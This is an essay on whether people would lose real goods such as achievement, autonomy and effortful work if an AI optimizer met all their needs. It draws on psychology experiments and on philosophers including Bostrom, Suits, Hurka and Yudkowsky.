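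This research gives defenders of achievement some support. Hobbies count as productive even though nobody needs the results, so people may get the benefit of productive time without doing anything useful for others. The woman who spends her winter evenings building a boat would be productive in this sense. But even an easy run around the park counts, and so does sex, so the research supports enjoying worthwhile activities more clearly than it supports achieving difficult things. And if Sharif and colleagues are right about socialising, she might be just as satisfied if she let someone else build the boat and spent the evenings with her friends.

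## Does doing a thing oneself add satisfaction that receiving it does not?

If the woman would enjoy a boat more because she had built it, even an optimizer that cares only about pleasure has a reason to leave timber in the shed instead of a finished boat. This reason is more direct than the paradox of hedonism, because it would apply however cleverly someone else aimed at her pleasure.

People might be more satisfied with what they make for any of three reasons, and an optimizer would have to respond to each differently. A woman who builds a boat may enjoy the work, in which case she needs that work or something equally enjoyable. Her pleasure may come from believing that she built the boat, in which case false memories would be enough. Or she may value having built it whether or not it pleases her, which matters on a desire theory of well-being but not on a hedonist one. Few experiments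 were designed to separate these explanations, though some help to do so.

### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

The best-known experiments are in *The IKEA effect* by Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011). Some of their 52 students assembled a plain IKEA storage box, and the others inspected an identical pre-assembled one. Everyone then bid real money for the box. Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders 48 cents, a premium of 63%. With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 58 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.5 for non-builders, but 3.8 is slightly below the midpoint of 4.

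In the next experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own creations, but other people would pay only 5 cents for them. Frogs and cranes folded by experts fetched 27 cents. Another 14 students guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents for their cranes, so they apparently didn't realise that their work looked worse to everyone else.

The researchers then gave 118 students small Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. The students worked in pairs, and each bid on their own set and their partner's.

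| Condition | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who had built their sets and left them standing bid significantly more for their own. In a last experiment with 39 students, those who finished an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, and those who had to stop two steps short bid $0.59, though they had all the pieces and could have finished it quickly at home. (Finished builders in this experiment bid almost twice as much as those in the first one, another sign that such small samples give unstable prices.)

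These results count against the idea that people value what they make only because they enjoyed making it. The students who took their Lego apart had spent the most time with it and had whatever fun building it offered, but they bid about half as much as those who left theirs assembled. Mochon, Norton and Ariely later traced the extra value people place on their own creations to feelings of competence, and found that it shrank when people had first affirmed their sense of self in another way. If that is right, people can get part of what building gives them from other sources, and an optimizer could supply some of those.

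The bids measure satisfaction imperfectly. A student may bid more for a box she built because she is proud of it, because she overrates its quality, or because she would feel foolish leaving it behind. The bids do not measure A, the value of having built the thing oneself, because a student who loses the auction has still built the box.

These experiments may also fail to protect achievement from a pleasure-maximizing optimizer, because even easy work can add satisfaction. Norton and colleagues recount that American housewives in the 1950s resisted cake mixes because the mixes made baking too easy. Manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and sales improved, though probably for several reasons. Assembling ten pieces of Lego is too easy to be much of an achievement on Bradford's account, yet it doubled what students would pay. An optimizer trying to give people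 the pride of making things would look for the least work that produced most of it, so it might deliver the woman's boat with only the last two planks left for her to add.

### The effort paradox

Two winters of work might still give the woman something that two planks would not. In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola review evidence that people treat effort both as something to avoid and as a source of value. People and other animals usually choose an easy task over a hard one when the reward is the same. But they also value things more when they had to work for them, and some people climb mountains and do crosswords without being paid.

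Psychologists explain the extra value in several ways, each with different consequences for a hedonist. One explanation is effort justification. Norton and colleagues describe a 1959 experiment in which women went through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group. Those who had the severe initiation liked the group best, supposedly because they needed to believe that the embarrassment had been worth it. This makes the extra value seem like self-deception, but that gives a hedonist no reason to discount it, since pleasure that rests on a mistake is still pleasure.

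Another explanation is that a reward feels better by contrast with the hardship before it, just as food tastes better to someone who is hungry. Norton and colleagues report that rats and starlings also prefer food that takes effort to get. Contrast could explain this, since these animals are unlikely to be justifying their choices. If contrast is responsible, an optimizer would have to leave people some real hardship, but they might not have to overcome it themselves.

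A third explanation, which the psychologist Robert Eisenberger called learned industriousness, is that effort comes to feel rewarding because rewards have often followed it. People who grew up with an optimizer that rewarded them regardless of what they did might never learn to enjoy effort, even if the optimizer never altered their minds directly.

None of this shows that effort increases a person's total pleasure. Norton and colleagues cite evidence that people rate their jobs among their least pleasurable activities and also among their most rewarding. A hedonist who counts only how people feel from moment to moment would weigh the unpleasantness of the work against any pride it later produces. Either could be greater, and the woman might lose more pleasure during her cold evenings in the shed than she gains from the finished boat.

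### The price of keeping control

Economists have measured what people will give up to decide things for themselves. In *The Control Premium* by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They also estimated their own and their partner's chances of being right. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. Ordinary overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the comparison uses participants' own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

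Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision themselves. One participant could make a decision about a project herself or hand it to another participant. She stated the minimum effort the other person would have to put in before she would hand it over. At that level of effort, the two options were equally attractive to her. The researchers then turned each option into a lottery with the same prizes and odds but no decision attached. If she had cared only about money, the two lotteries would have been worth the same to her. On average, people valued the lottery that matched handing over the decision about 17% more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to keep the decision.

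Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to test whether people want control out of a desire for independence from others, power or self-reliance. To their surprise, only self-reliance made a significant difference in either country. If they are right, people would presumably be about as reluctant to hand a decision to an optimizer as to another person, because their main objection is not to someone else's interference.

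The premiums are real but modest. A participant who will sacrifice 8% to 15% should hand over the bet once her partner's is worth about 9% to 18% more than her own. An optimizer that chose far better than people do would easily exceed that margin, which supports the view that autonomy is overrated. But someone who gives up one bet still runs the rest of her life, and she might demand much more to give up control of her work, home and friendships together. People may also pay for control because they expect to enjoy it, so the payments don't show that control gives no pleasure.

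### Plants and visitors in nursing homes

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's 1976 experiment in a Connecticut nursing home is still the classic evidence that control improves wellbeing. An administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, offered each of them a plant to look after, and let them choose which evening to watch a film. He told 44 residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They received plants too, but the nurses watered the plants, and the staff chose the evening for their film.

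Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of residents on the first floor had improved, compared with 21% on the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as clearly significant, and later published a correction. A standard test on these numbers gives about a 9% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

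Even that test overstates the evidence, because it treats the 91 residents as independent cases. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so a kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one floor could have produced the difference. The floor given more control got an encouraging talk, a plant to care for and a choice of movie night all at once, so no one can tell which of them helped.

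In another nursing-home experiment the same year, the psychologist Richard Schulz tested whether control over an event helps people more than being able to predict it. Some of the 40 residents chose when students would visit and for how long, others were told the times in advance, and the rest had unannounced visits or none. The first two groups did better than the rest, but residents with control did no better than those who only knew the schedule. An optimizer could provide that predictability without giving people control. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later found that the first two groups declined after the visits stopped, while the others stayed much the same. Having predictable visits and then losing them may have been worse for residents than never having them.

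### Autonomy and competence as psychological needs

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, makes the much broader claim that all human beings need autonomy, competence and relatedness (close relationships) to live well, as they need food to stay healthy. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) defines autonomy as a sense of volition and self-direction, and competence as a sense of mastery, efficacy and accomplishment.

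By these definitions, the needs are for what Martela and Ryan call "specific types of satisfying experiences". Unlike autonomy in Raz's sense and achievement in Bradford's, they require only that people feel self-directed and capable. Someone could meet both needs through false memories, so even if the theory is correct, it doesn't show that an optimizer must leave people anything real to do. A gift can also make people feel more autonomous, as it did for the recipients in the German income trial.

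The evidence extends well beyond rich Western countries. Martela et al. (2022) cite, for example, a study of students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States by Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015). In all four countries, students who felt more autonomous, competent and connected reported higher wellbeing, regardless of how much they wanted those things. This counts against the skeptical view that autonomy benefits only people who want it, although a hedonist can reply that feeling free is pleasant even for people who never asked for it.

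Kukita, Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi (2022) asked people at various moments during the day what they were doing and how they felt. Their sense of autonomy predicted their mood better than whether they were working, studying, playing or resting. Mood kept improving as autonomy rose, but engagement and a sense of meaning levelled off once autonomy was moderate. An optimizer might therefore take over some decisions without making people's activities feel less meaningful.

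Calling something a need implies that people can't do well without it, which is harder to show than that they tend to do better with it. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, point out that the statistical methods researchers usually apply to the theory cannot test claims of necessity. Autonomous people could be more satisfied on average even if many people with little autonomy were content.

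One widely used questionnaire gives separate scores for how far a need is satisfied and how far it is frustrated. Murphy, Watts and colleagues concluded in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales* that it probably does not validly measure frustration, and a 2025 replication also found that the two scores are opposite ends of one scale. The questionnaire therefore can't help answer Mathison's question of whether lacking autonomy is bad in itself or only the absence of something good.

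### Is freedom the key to happiness?

In *Beyond Hedonism*, a paper in *The Journal of Positive Psychology*, the psychologists Jason Payne and Ulrich Schimmack examined whether people consider anything besides how they feel when they judge how well their lives are going. Their claim is narrower than ScienceAlert's 2026 report that the research suggests freedom is a "single important ingredient to happiness". They surveyed more than 1,200 adults in Canada and Britain about the previous four weeks, covering their satisfaction, their good and bad feelings, and how far their lives met each of the three needs, according to the University of Toronto's *The secret to life satisfaction?*.

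Among people with similar feelings, those who felt more autonomous were more satisfied with their lives. Competence and relatedness were linked to satisfaction only to the extent that they were linked to feeling good. Simon Fraser University's *Feeling good, feeling free* (2026) calls autonomy "a better gauge of happiness" than pleasure, but that claim does not appear in the paper's abstract. ScienceAlert also notes that feelings explained a substantial part of people's judgements.

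If the result holds up, autonomy and achievement matter to people in different ways. People appear to value a sense of running their own lives for more than the pleasure it brings, so the enjoyment of doing something oneself, or of believing one has, can't explain why they value it. A sense of competence, the nearest thing in the survey to achievement, appears to affect their judgements only through how it feels. This strongly supports the skeptics on achievement, though feeling capable is not the same as having achieved something.

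The survey took place at one point in time, so satisfaction could be producing the sense of autonomy. Someone who is pleased with her life may look back on it and feel that she chose it. People's memories of their feelings over four weeks are also an imperfect measure, so autonomy's link to satisfaction may partly reflect pleasure that the questions missed. Autonomy may also not always be the factor that stands out. Replication Index's *Homo Hedonimus* (2022) cites an earlier study by Payne and Schimmack in which "environmental mastery", a sense of managing one's life and surroundings, also predicted satisfaction beyond what feelings predicted. This kind of mastery sounds at least as close to competence as to autonomy.

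### Working with AI

In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied what happens when people hand AI part of a task they would otherwise do themselves. The more than 3,500 participants wrote Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did a second without it, while others did both alone (Braun 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

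AI help improved people's work, making their performance reviews longer and more analytical and their emails warmer. But the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a reprint of the researchers' own summary, reports that when people moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (their interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same for people who had worked alone throughout. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), people who had used AI did no better on the second task, and sometimes slightly worse.

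Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most stimulating parts of a task and leaves people feeling less in control of the result. Their data fit this poorly, because when people went back to working alone on a second task, their sense of control rose again but their motivation fell. If a sense of control made the work enjoyable, as self-determination theory would predict, the second task should have felt better.

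A simpler possibility is that a task feels duller after an easier or more interesting one. *Creating a model of cross-task motivation*, a review of research on how one task affects the next, describes contrast effects in which a very interesting task made the following one seem less interesting. On this explanation, people enjoy doing things themselves less after using AI mainly because they are comparing the two. People whose optimizer helped them with everything would never have to switch back to working without help, so the experiments don't show that they would be bored.

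The effect also depends on what the AI does. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students' motivation rose when they learned with AI instead of by conventional methods. Students with an AI tutor still have to do the learning themselves, whereas someone who has an AI write an email has little left to do. Having a patient teacher in her shed might make the woman more eager to build, while being given a boat overnight could put her off building anything else.

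### Believing without doing

In nearly all these experiments, people who did something also knew that they had done it. To test whether the belief is enough, researchers could let everyone build a box and then secretly swap half the boxes for identical ones built by strangers. They could also persuade some people that they had built a box when they had not. If those people were as pleased as real builders, the pleasure would come from the belief. If they would pay to have really built one, even after learning that it would feel no different, that would show they valued building it apart from the pleasure.

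The nearest evidence concerns belief in free will. PsyPost's *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* describes three studies, and in the last, an experiment, people were encouraged to believe more strongly in their own free will. Their mood improved, though nobody had given them any new choices. Similarly, the students who folded the paper cranes priced them based on an opinion of their quality that other people didn't share. These results make it plausible that an optimizer could produce some of the satisfaction people get from doing and choosing things themselves by changing only what they believed. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues and the study by Payne and Schimmack suggest that some people would still feel they had missed something if they knew this had been done.

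### When the link can be broken

All of this evidence comes from people whose feelings depend on what happens to them in the ordinary way. An optimizer that could alter feelings directly could make the overnight boat at least as satisfying as one she had built, without leaving the two planks unfinished. It would not need to deceive her, because she could know that she had done nothing and still feel prouder of her boat than any boatbuilder ever has.

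But a hedonist optimizer that could not alter her feelings directly would have to take the experiments into account. It would let her do enough of the building to feel proud, let her keep control where giving it up would bother her, and tell her in advance when the wood was coming.

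## Is losing these goods a serious objection to a world run by an optimizer?

People who no longer need a wage, such as retirees and heirs, keep most of their projects and choices, and most of their chances to fail. If a retired engineer builds a boat in her garden and the planks don't fit, the boat leaks, and nobody steps in to repair it. An optimizer could take away these projects, choices and chances to fail too, so the objection describes a much bigger change than the one retirees and heirs go through.

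### How far the human evidence reaches

Few of the people who came into money even gave up work. The Swedish lottery winners and the Dutch millionaires mostly kept working, and the Germans with a guaranteed income knew that it would stop after three years. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher, who welcomes the end of work, cites basic-income trials as grounds for hoping that people without jobs would not become idle. But he grants that a world of rampant automation might be different, and that "we cannot run the exact experiment just yet".

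The evidence could mislead in either direction. Unemployed Germans seem to have suffered partly because other people had jobs and expected them to have one. If nobody had a job, nobody would be breaking that norm, and a life without work might be easier to enjoy than it is now. But contented retirees have decades of work behind them, and someone born after an optimizer took over would have nothing similar to look back on.

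Surveys also measure only satisfaction, and more data of the same kind would not change that. The skeptic can correctly answer that nobody has yet shown a large loss, which is a good reply to anyone who predicts that people under an optimizer would be miserable. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks achievement is good in itself, because no questionnaire could detect how much value a loss of achievement had removed, however large the amount.

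The philosophical arguments don't show how large the loss is either, and attempts to calculate it tend to depend on the author's assumptions. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores a life by adding its happiness and its meaning, each multiplied by a weight. A present-day life scores 0.58, while a life in a future where happiness rises to 0.95 and meaning falls to 0.05 scores only 0.41. If the weights add up to one, meaning must have 60% of the total. If happiness had 60% instead, a life in the same future would score 0.59.

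### Shallow and deep redundancy

The fullest treatment of such a future is Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which supposes a "solved world" where practical tasks no longer need people and people can reshape human nature itself. As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of human redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the jobs, while deep redundancy means that people's efforts on their own behalf become pointless too. Nobody would need to exercise, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and nobody would need to study, because an AI could edit new skills into their brains.

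Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is a fairly superficial problem that could be largely solved by a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, nature, conversation and the arts. The evidence on retirement gives him some support, but none of it is about deep redundancy, because a retired engineer's efforts still make a difference to her garden, her fitness and her grandchildren.

Deep redundancy might extend even to caring for grandchildren. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents with access to a perfect substitute would be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did the parenting themselves. A child's drawing for its parents is one of the few things an AI could not do better. Raising a family is among Bradford's examples of achievement, and many people who care little about boats or mountains would count it as their own achievement. Deep redundancy would therefore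 affect people who lose nothing when they retire.

Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work. If "work" means paid work, contented retirees are evidence against the objection, at least with regard to satisfaction. The objection is more plausible if "work" means any skilled effort to change the world, which is roughly what Karl Marx thought people would still want to do once nobody had to. But it is then unclear whether people could work in this sense if they could have the product without working.

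### Bostrom's five replies

Bostrom is broadly optimistic, and he builds up his picture of a good life in stages, starting with pleasure. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing", and that people who sneer at it might change their minds if they sampled what advanced technology could offer. They might, but this is weak evidence. People who sample an addictive drug may change their minds too, and Parfit's Addiction case suggests that wanting more of something doesn't show that it does a person good.

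Bostrom's next stage is rich experience, which he calls "experience texture". People could take their pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He then adds activity done for its own sake, and artificial purpose, which means setting an arbitrary goal to have something to pursue. For example, a golfer's goal is to get a ball into 18 holes using only a golf club. Because using only the club is part of the goal, an AI that put the ball in the hole would not be helping.

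The last stage is social entanglement. Some of what people want from one another has to come from a particular person. Scott Alexander, a blogger, discusses several examples in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*. A grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and a machine can't take a descendant's place. One person could also pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would make a real difference. Alexander finds this kind of arrangement gimmicky, which seems right, since the climber would do more good by talking the first person out of the pledge. A sports team whose town cares whether it wins is a more natural case.

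A simpler reason competition would survive is that positional goods, such as first place in a contest, remain limited however advanced technology becomes, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). In an example from the Clearer Thinking interview, two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht. But giving one person first place denies it to everyone else, so positional goods more reliably give people things to do than improve their wellbeing.

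Pleasure and rich experience would compensate people for goods they had lost, while activity, artificial purpose and social ties would let them keep some of those goods. Bostrom doesn't have to establish what achievements are worth if people keep them, but he does if he claims that bliss makes up for losing them. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one source of value against another, and that without such an explanation we can't tell whether the compensation is enough.

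Hammerton also describes an exchange over whether deeply redundant people could have meaningful lives. On Thaddeus Metz's theory they could not, because a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good things around them wouldn't be enough. For the woman in the shed, this would mean admiring fine boats without building any. That might give her life meaning, but it would be a different good from the one she loses.

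### A utopia of games

The idea that people could keep achievement after everything useful had been done is older than Bostrom's book. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers, discuss the definition and its value. Thomas Hurka, who wrote the first of them, sets out its three parts:

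- There is a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain.
- Rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, such as taking a helicopter.
- The players accept the rules willingly, because the rules make the game possible.

A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could. The woman in the shed would be playing one if an optimizer offered her a boat and she turned it down to build her own. Suits imagined a utopia where people could have anything by asking for it telepathically. One of his characters decides to build houses by carpentry anyway, because it takes more skill. Suits concluded that everyone in such a world would mainly play games, and that playing games is therefore the highest good.

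Hurka rejects that conclusion but thinks playing good games is one of the things worth doing for their own sake. His reason is that difficulty is good in itself, and he offers a simple way to score it. Each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose the woman launches her boat by finishing the hull and the rigging, and finishes each of those by completing two smaller jobs. The four small jobs score one point each, the hull and the rigging three each, and the launch seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would score only seven. If she got the boat by pressing a button, she would score one.

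A game player can also love the difficulty for its own sake, and Hurka counts this as a second good. He thinks that when something is good, it is also good to love it for whatever makes it good. A boatbuilder who has no other way to get a boat may only want to finish, but one who turns down a free boat presumably chose the work partly because it is hard. By offering the free boat, an optimizer might even improve her achievement in this respect.

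But Hurka thinks a utopia of games would lack something. In his view, freeing a country from oppression is a greater achievement than winning a chess tournament, even if the two are equally difficult. People in Suits's utopia could copy everything that farmers and doctors do today, but nobody would go hungry or untreated if they stopped. Anything good they produced would have existed without them. Hurka still allows that such a world may be better on balance than any world in which people's efforts are needed. Hurka (2019) adds in the New Statesman that achievement is only one human good, along with pleasure, understanding and love.

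Hurka's scoring system compares achievements with one another but not with other goods, such as an hour of pain relief, so it can't establish how much people would lose if they stopped achieving things. It does suggest that some people would lose more than others. A hobby boatbuilder who never expected anyone to need her boat would keep nearly everything Hurka values in her project, while a medical researcher would keep much less.

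In the second paper, John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, a utopia of games would be easier to defend, because people can play at things that aren't difficult. But his view is less reassuring to someone worried about losing achievement, because people can play without achieving anything, as children do when they splash in a pool.

### Do chosen obstacles have real stakes?

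A critic of Suits can say that the woman is only pretending. She can get an identical boat by asking, so nothing depends on whether hers floats.

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) warns that automation could block achievement, undermine autonomy and turn people into passive recipients of wellbeing. He considers whether people could merge with machines so that their efforts still counted, which he calls a cyborg utopia, or retreat from practical affairs into a "virtual utopia" of game-like activities. He prefers the second. According to Vector's review of the book, also titled *Automation and Utopia*, this utopia is virtual because people have emotionally and morally meaningful dealings with one another while the stakes stay relatively low. It need not involve headsets or simulations.

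In his chapter on the post-work future, Danaher defines games as partly a matter of triviality, meaning that winning must not serve any higher purpose. He argues that people can still develop real skills, make real friends and feel real frustration in games. He also thinks craftsmanship suffers when people have to earn a living from it, so a cabinetmaker might make better cabinets if nobody had to buy them. That seems true of some cabinetmakers, but others probably do their best work because a customer is waiting.

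Danaher acknowledges that the automation that frees people from bad jobs would also take over science and the relief of suffering, which are among the activities people find most meaningful. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, he and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe a milder version of the problem in existing workplaces. They argue that AI creates "achievement gaps", which could limit people's access to meaningful work.

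The complaint about stakes concerns both whether other people need the result and whether the woman loses anything if she fails, and an optimizer could treat these separately. An optimizer that can supply everything can't preserve other people's need without withholding something. But it could agree not to give her another boat for five years if hers sinks, so that she would lose something by failing even though no one else would.

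Some people might want to risk more than a lost boat. Alexander was most impressed by Bostrom's passing suggestion that there could be zones where the optimizer never intervenes, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. He asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help. Ignoring her would respect the choice she made before the climb but not the one she is making now. Most projects don't raise this problem. Building a boat can be difficult and worthwhile even if someone will rescue the builder from drowning.

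Alexander doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly what a weightlifter would lift next year from his genes and training plan, the contest would reward little except perfect attendance at the gym. Yorke (2018) goes further, arguing that Suits's utopia fails by its own standards because it requires a culture so unlike ours that we can't imagine what people would play there. In related work, he excludes games such as chess that would bore people with endless time to study them.

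These worries seem exaggerated. People still play chess, though computers have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s. A machine's knowledge of a game doesn't spoil it for players who lack that knowledge. Even if an optimizer can predict with certainty that the woman's third plank will split, she still has to find out for herself unless it tells her. The worries are more serious for people who have enhanced their own minds until nothing is difficult for them. They would need harder games, and Yorke is right that nobody can say much about what those would be like.

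### Who is steering?

The discussion so far concerns achievement, but a person could have many real projects and still have little control over how her life goes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, discusses this problem in the essay *Free to Optimize*. He sees two ways that help from a much more capable being could harm people. The help could be so powerful that outcomes no longer depend on people's choices, or people could trust it so completely that they stop using their own strength. He notes that some children with huge trust funds never become strong, but says we have little experience of being cared for by something much more intelligent than we are.

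In his main example, an AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750, but it wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. If it had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. So she was going to end up with a million whatever she did, even though the AI seems to have hardly interfered. A second AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn the rest. Its gift is far larger, but she has more control, because every dollar she earns adds to her total.

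| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

This is a problem for the policy of letting the woman try to build her boat and delivering one only if she fails, which looked attractive on the desire theory. That policy is a top-up, so whether she has a boat in two years no longer depends on her. But it is still up to her whether she builds one, so the policy protects her achievement better than it protects her control over the outcome.

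Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI might give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, instead of answering individual needs. People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying for exceptions to it. In the proposed world, timber might never rot and illness might never occur, but nobody would step in to finish someone's boat for them. He offers this as a minimum standard for any better proposal. He also rules out having the AI secretly stand by to help, because people can want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do.

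The proposal fits Raz's view that deliberate interference threatens autonomy in a way that natural conditions need not. But an optimizer that could predict what everyone would do under each possible set of rules would be choosing their futures when it chose the rules. Yudkowsky allows that a person might care how the AI reaches its decisions as well as what it does. If so, the optimizer would have to pick rules for general reasons, without predicting how each life would turn out. That request is at least clear, though nobody outside the system could easily check whether the optimizer had complied.

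### Engineered bliss

Some people think the discussion gives too much weight to struggle. The British philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, a conversation with Raal (2025), he distinguishes three ways to do this: stimulating the brain with electrodes, taking better drugs, and changing the genes that set people's usual mood. He favours the third. If human feelings now range from −10 to +10, he would like them to range from +70 to +100.

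People would still have better and worse days. When a plank split, the woman might drop from +95 to +75, so she would notice that something was wrong and have a reason to fix it. Pearce calls pleasure "the engine of meaning" in reply to critics who say that meaning is more important than happiness. Depressed people often find life meaningless, and the more pleasant an experience is, the more meaningful it seems.

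This observation is probably correct about feelings of meaning, but it doesn't show that a life is meaningful whenever it feels so, which is what his critics dispute. Nor is it certain that people who felt wonderful even at their lowest would still spend two winters on a boat. Pearce suggests studying people who are naturally cheerful nearly all the time. They would be useful evidence, but they live among others who need things from them.

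Pearce's proposal leaves room for achievement. He tells Raal that raising people's usual mood would let them stay engaged with the real world, and that retreating into Nozick's experience machine would be repugnant while the world still has serious problems. He sees nothing wrong with using the machine once people have met their obligations, and would like to enter one in old age. A woman with the mood-raising genes Pearce proposes could build her own boat and enjoy it enormously. An optimizer could therefore offer bliss and still leave people their projects, so an argument for bliss is not in itself an argument for finishing those projects for them.

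### Three worlds for the boatbuilder

The strength of the objection depends on what the optimizer does. Suppose it could give the woman any of three lives. In the first, it meets her practical needs, keeps her healthy and leaves her projects to her. In the second, it completes every project she thinks of before she can start. In the third, it gives her continuous pleasure directly, and she does nothing else. The table shows how strong the objection is to each life.

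| Theory of wellbeing | Projects left to her | Projects completed for her | Pleasure supplied directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | None | None, if she gets as much pleasure in other ways | None |
| Desire theory | Weak, unless she wants others to need her work | Strong while she wants to build things herself | Strong while she wants more than pleasure |
| Objective list | Weak | Moderate or strong, depending on what achievement and autonomy are worth | Strong, because she loses friendship and knowledge as well |
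| Hybrid view | Weak | Moderate or strong, if she would have enjoyed or wanted the building | Strong, if she would have enjoyed or wanted a fuller life |

No theory provides a strong general objection to leaving a hobby boatbuilder's projects to her. She keeps the difficulty, the competence and the choice of what to do. Nobody else needs her boat, which is a small loss for her, but not being needed would be a large loss for the ferryman who wants the islanders to depend on him.

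Theories of well-being disagree most about the case where the optimizer completes everything for a person. On the simplest desire theory, the objection no longer applies if the optimizer also changes what she wants. On an objective list theory, it still applies, but its strength depends on how much achievement and autonomy count relative to other goods, which nobody has established.

A hedonist should prefer a life of direct pleasure if it is the most pleasant one available. Everyone else can object to more in that life than the loss of achievement and autonomy. A reader who recoils from it may be reacting mainly to the loneliness, as with Nozick's experience machine.

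The objection compares these lives with one another. Even the second might be better than many lives today. Someone in constant pain could reasonably accept a cure even if it meant being handed finished boats for the rest of her life. But an optimizer powerful enough to finish every project is also powerful enough to leave some alone, so she shouldn't have to give up building her own boat to be cured.

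Temptation might make it harder to leave projects alone than it sounds. If the woman can ask for a finished boat at any time, she may give in on the first cold evening and regret it in the spring. An optimizer could let her decide in advance to have such requests refused for a time, as people today ask a casino to turn them away. It would need to be careful about forcing this on anyone. A neighbour who only wants to go sailing has no reason to spend two winters building a boat just because philosophers value difficulty.

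### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

People may have to decide what an optimizer should do before anyone has settled whether achievement and autonomy are good in themselves. Let p be the probability that they are, L the loss from giving them up if they are, and C the loss from keeping them. The expected loss from giving them up is pL, so keeping them is better when pL is greater than C.

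Suppose the probability that achievement and autonomy matter in themselves (p) is 0.3, the loss from giving them up if they do matter (L) is 40, and the amount of other good people give up to keep them (C) is 10. The expected loss from giving them up is 12, which is more than 10, so people should keep them even though they probably don't matter in themselves. The units could be amounts of pleasure, since nearly every theory counts pleasure as good for the person who feels it. An L of 40 would then mean that, if achievement and autonomy matter, a person should be willing to give up 40 units of pleasure to keep them.

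The two kinds of skeptic dispute different parts of the calculation. Someone who thinks these goods are dispensable puts p close to zero. Someone who thinks they are overrated may put p at 0.9 but L at only 10, which gives an expected loss of 9, and so would give them up for a gain of 10. Defenders therefore need to do more than show that achievement is good in itself, since that raises p but doesn't show that L is large.

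How much we lose by keeping these goods depends heavily on which lives we compare. If the woman is left to build her own boat, she loses two years of sailing and has some cold evenings, but the satisfaction of building may well make up for that. C could then be close to zero or negative, and a small chance that achievement matters would be enough to justify keeping them. The loss is much larger if keeping one's projects means giving up bliss beyond anything people now feel, though Pearce's proposal suggests that people could have both.

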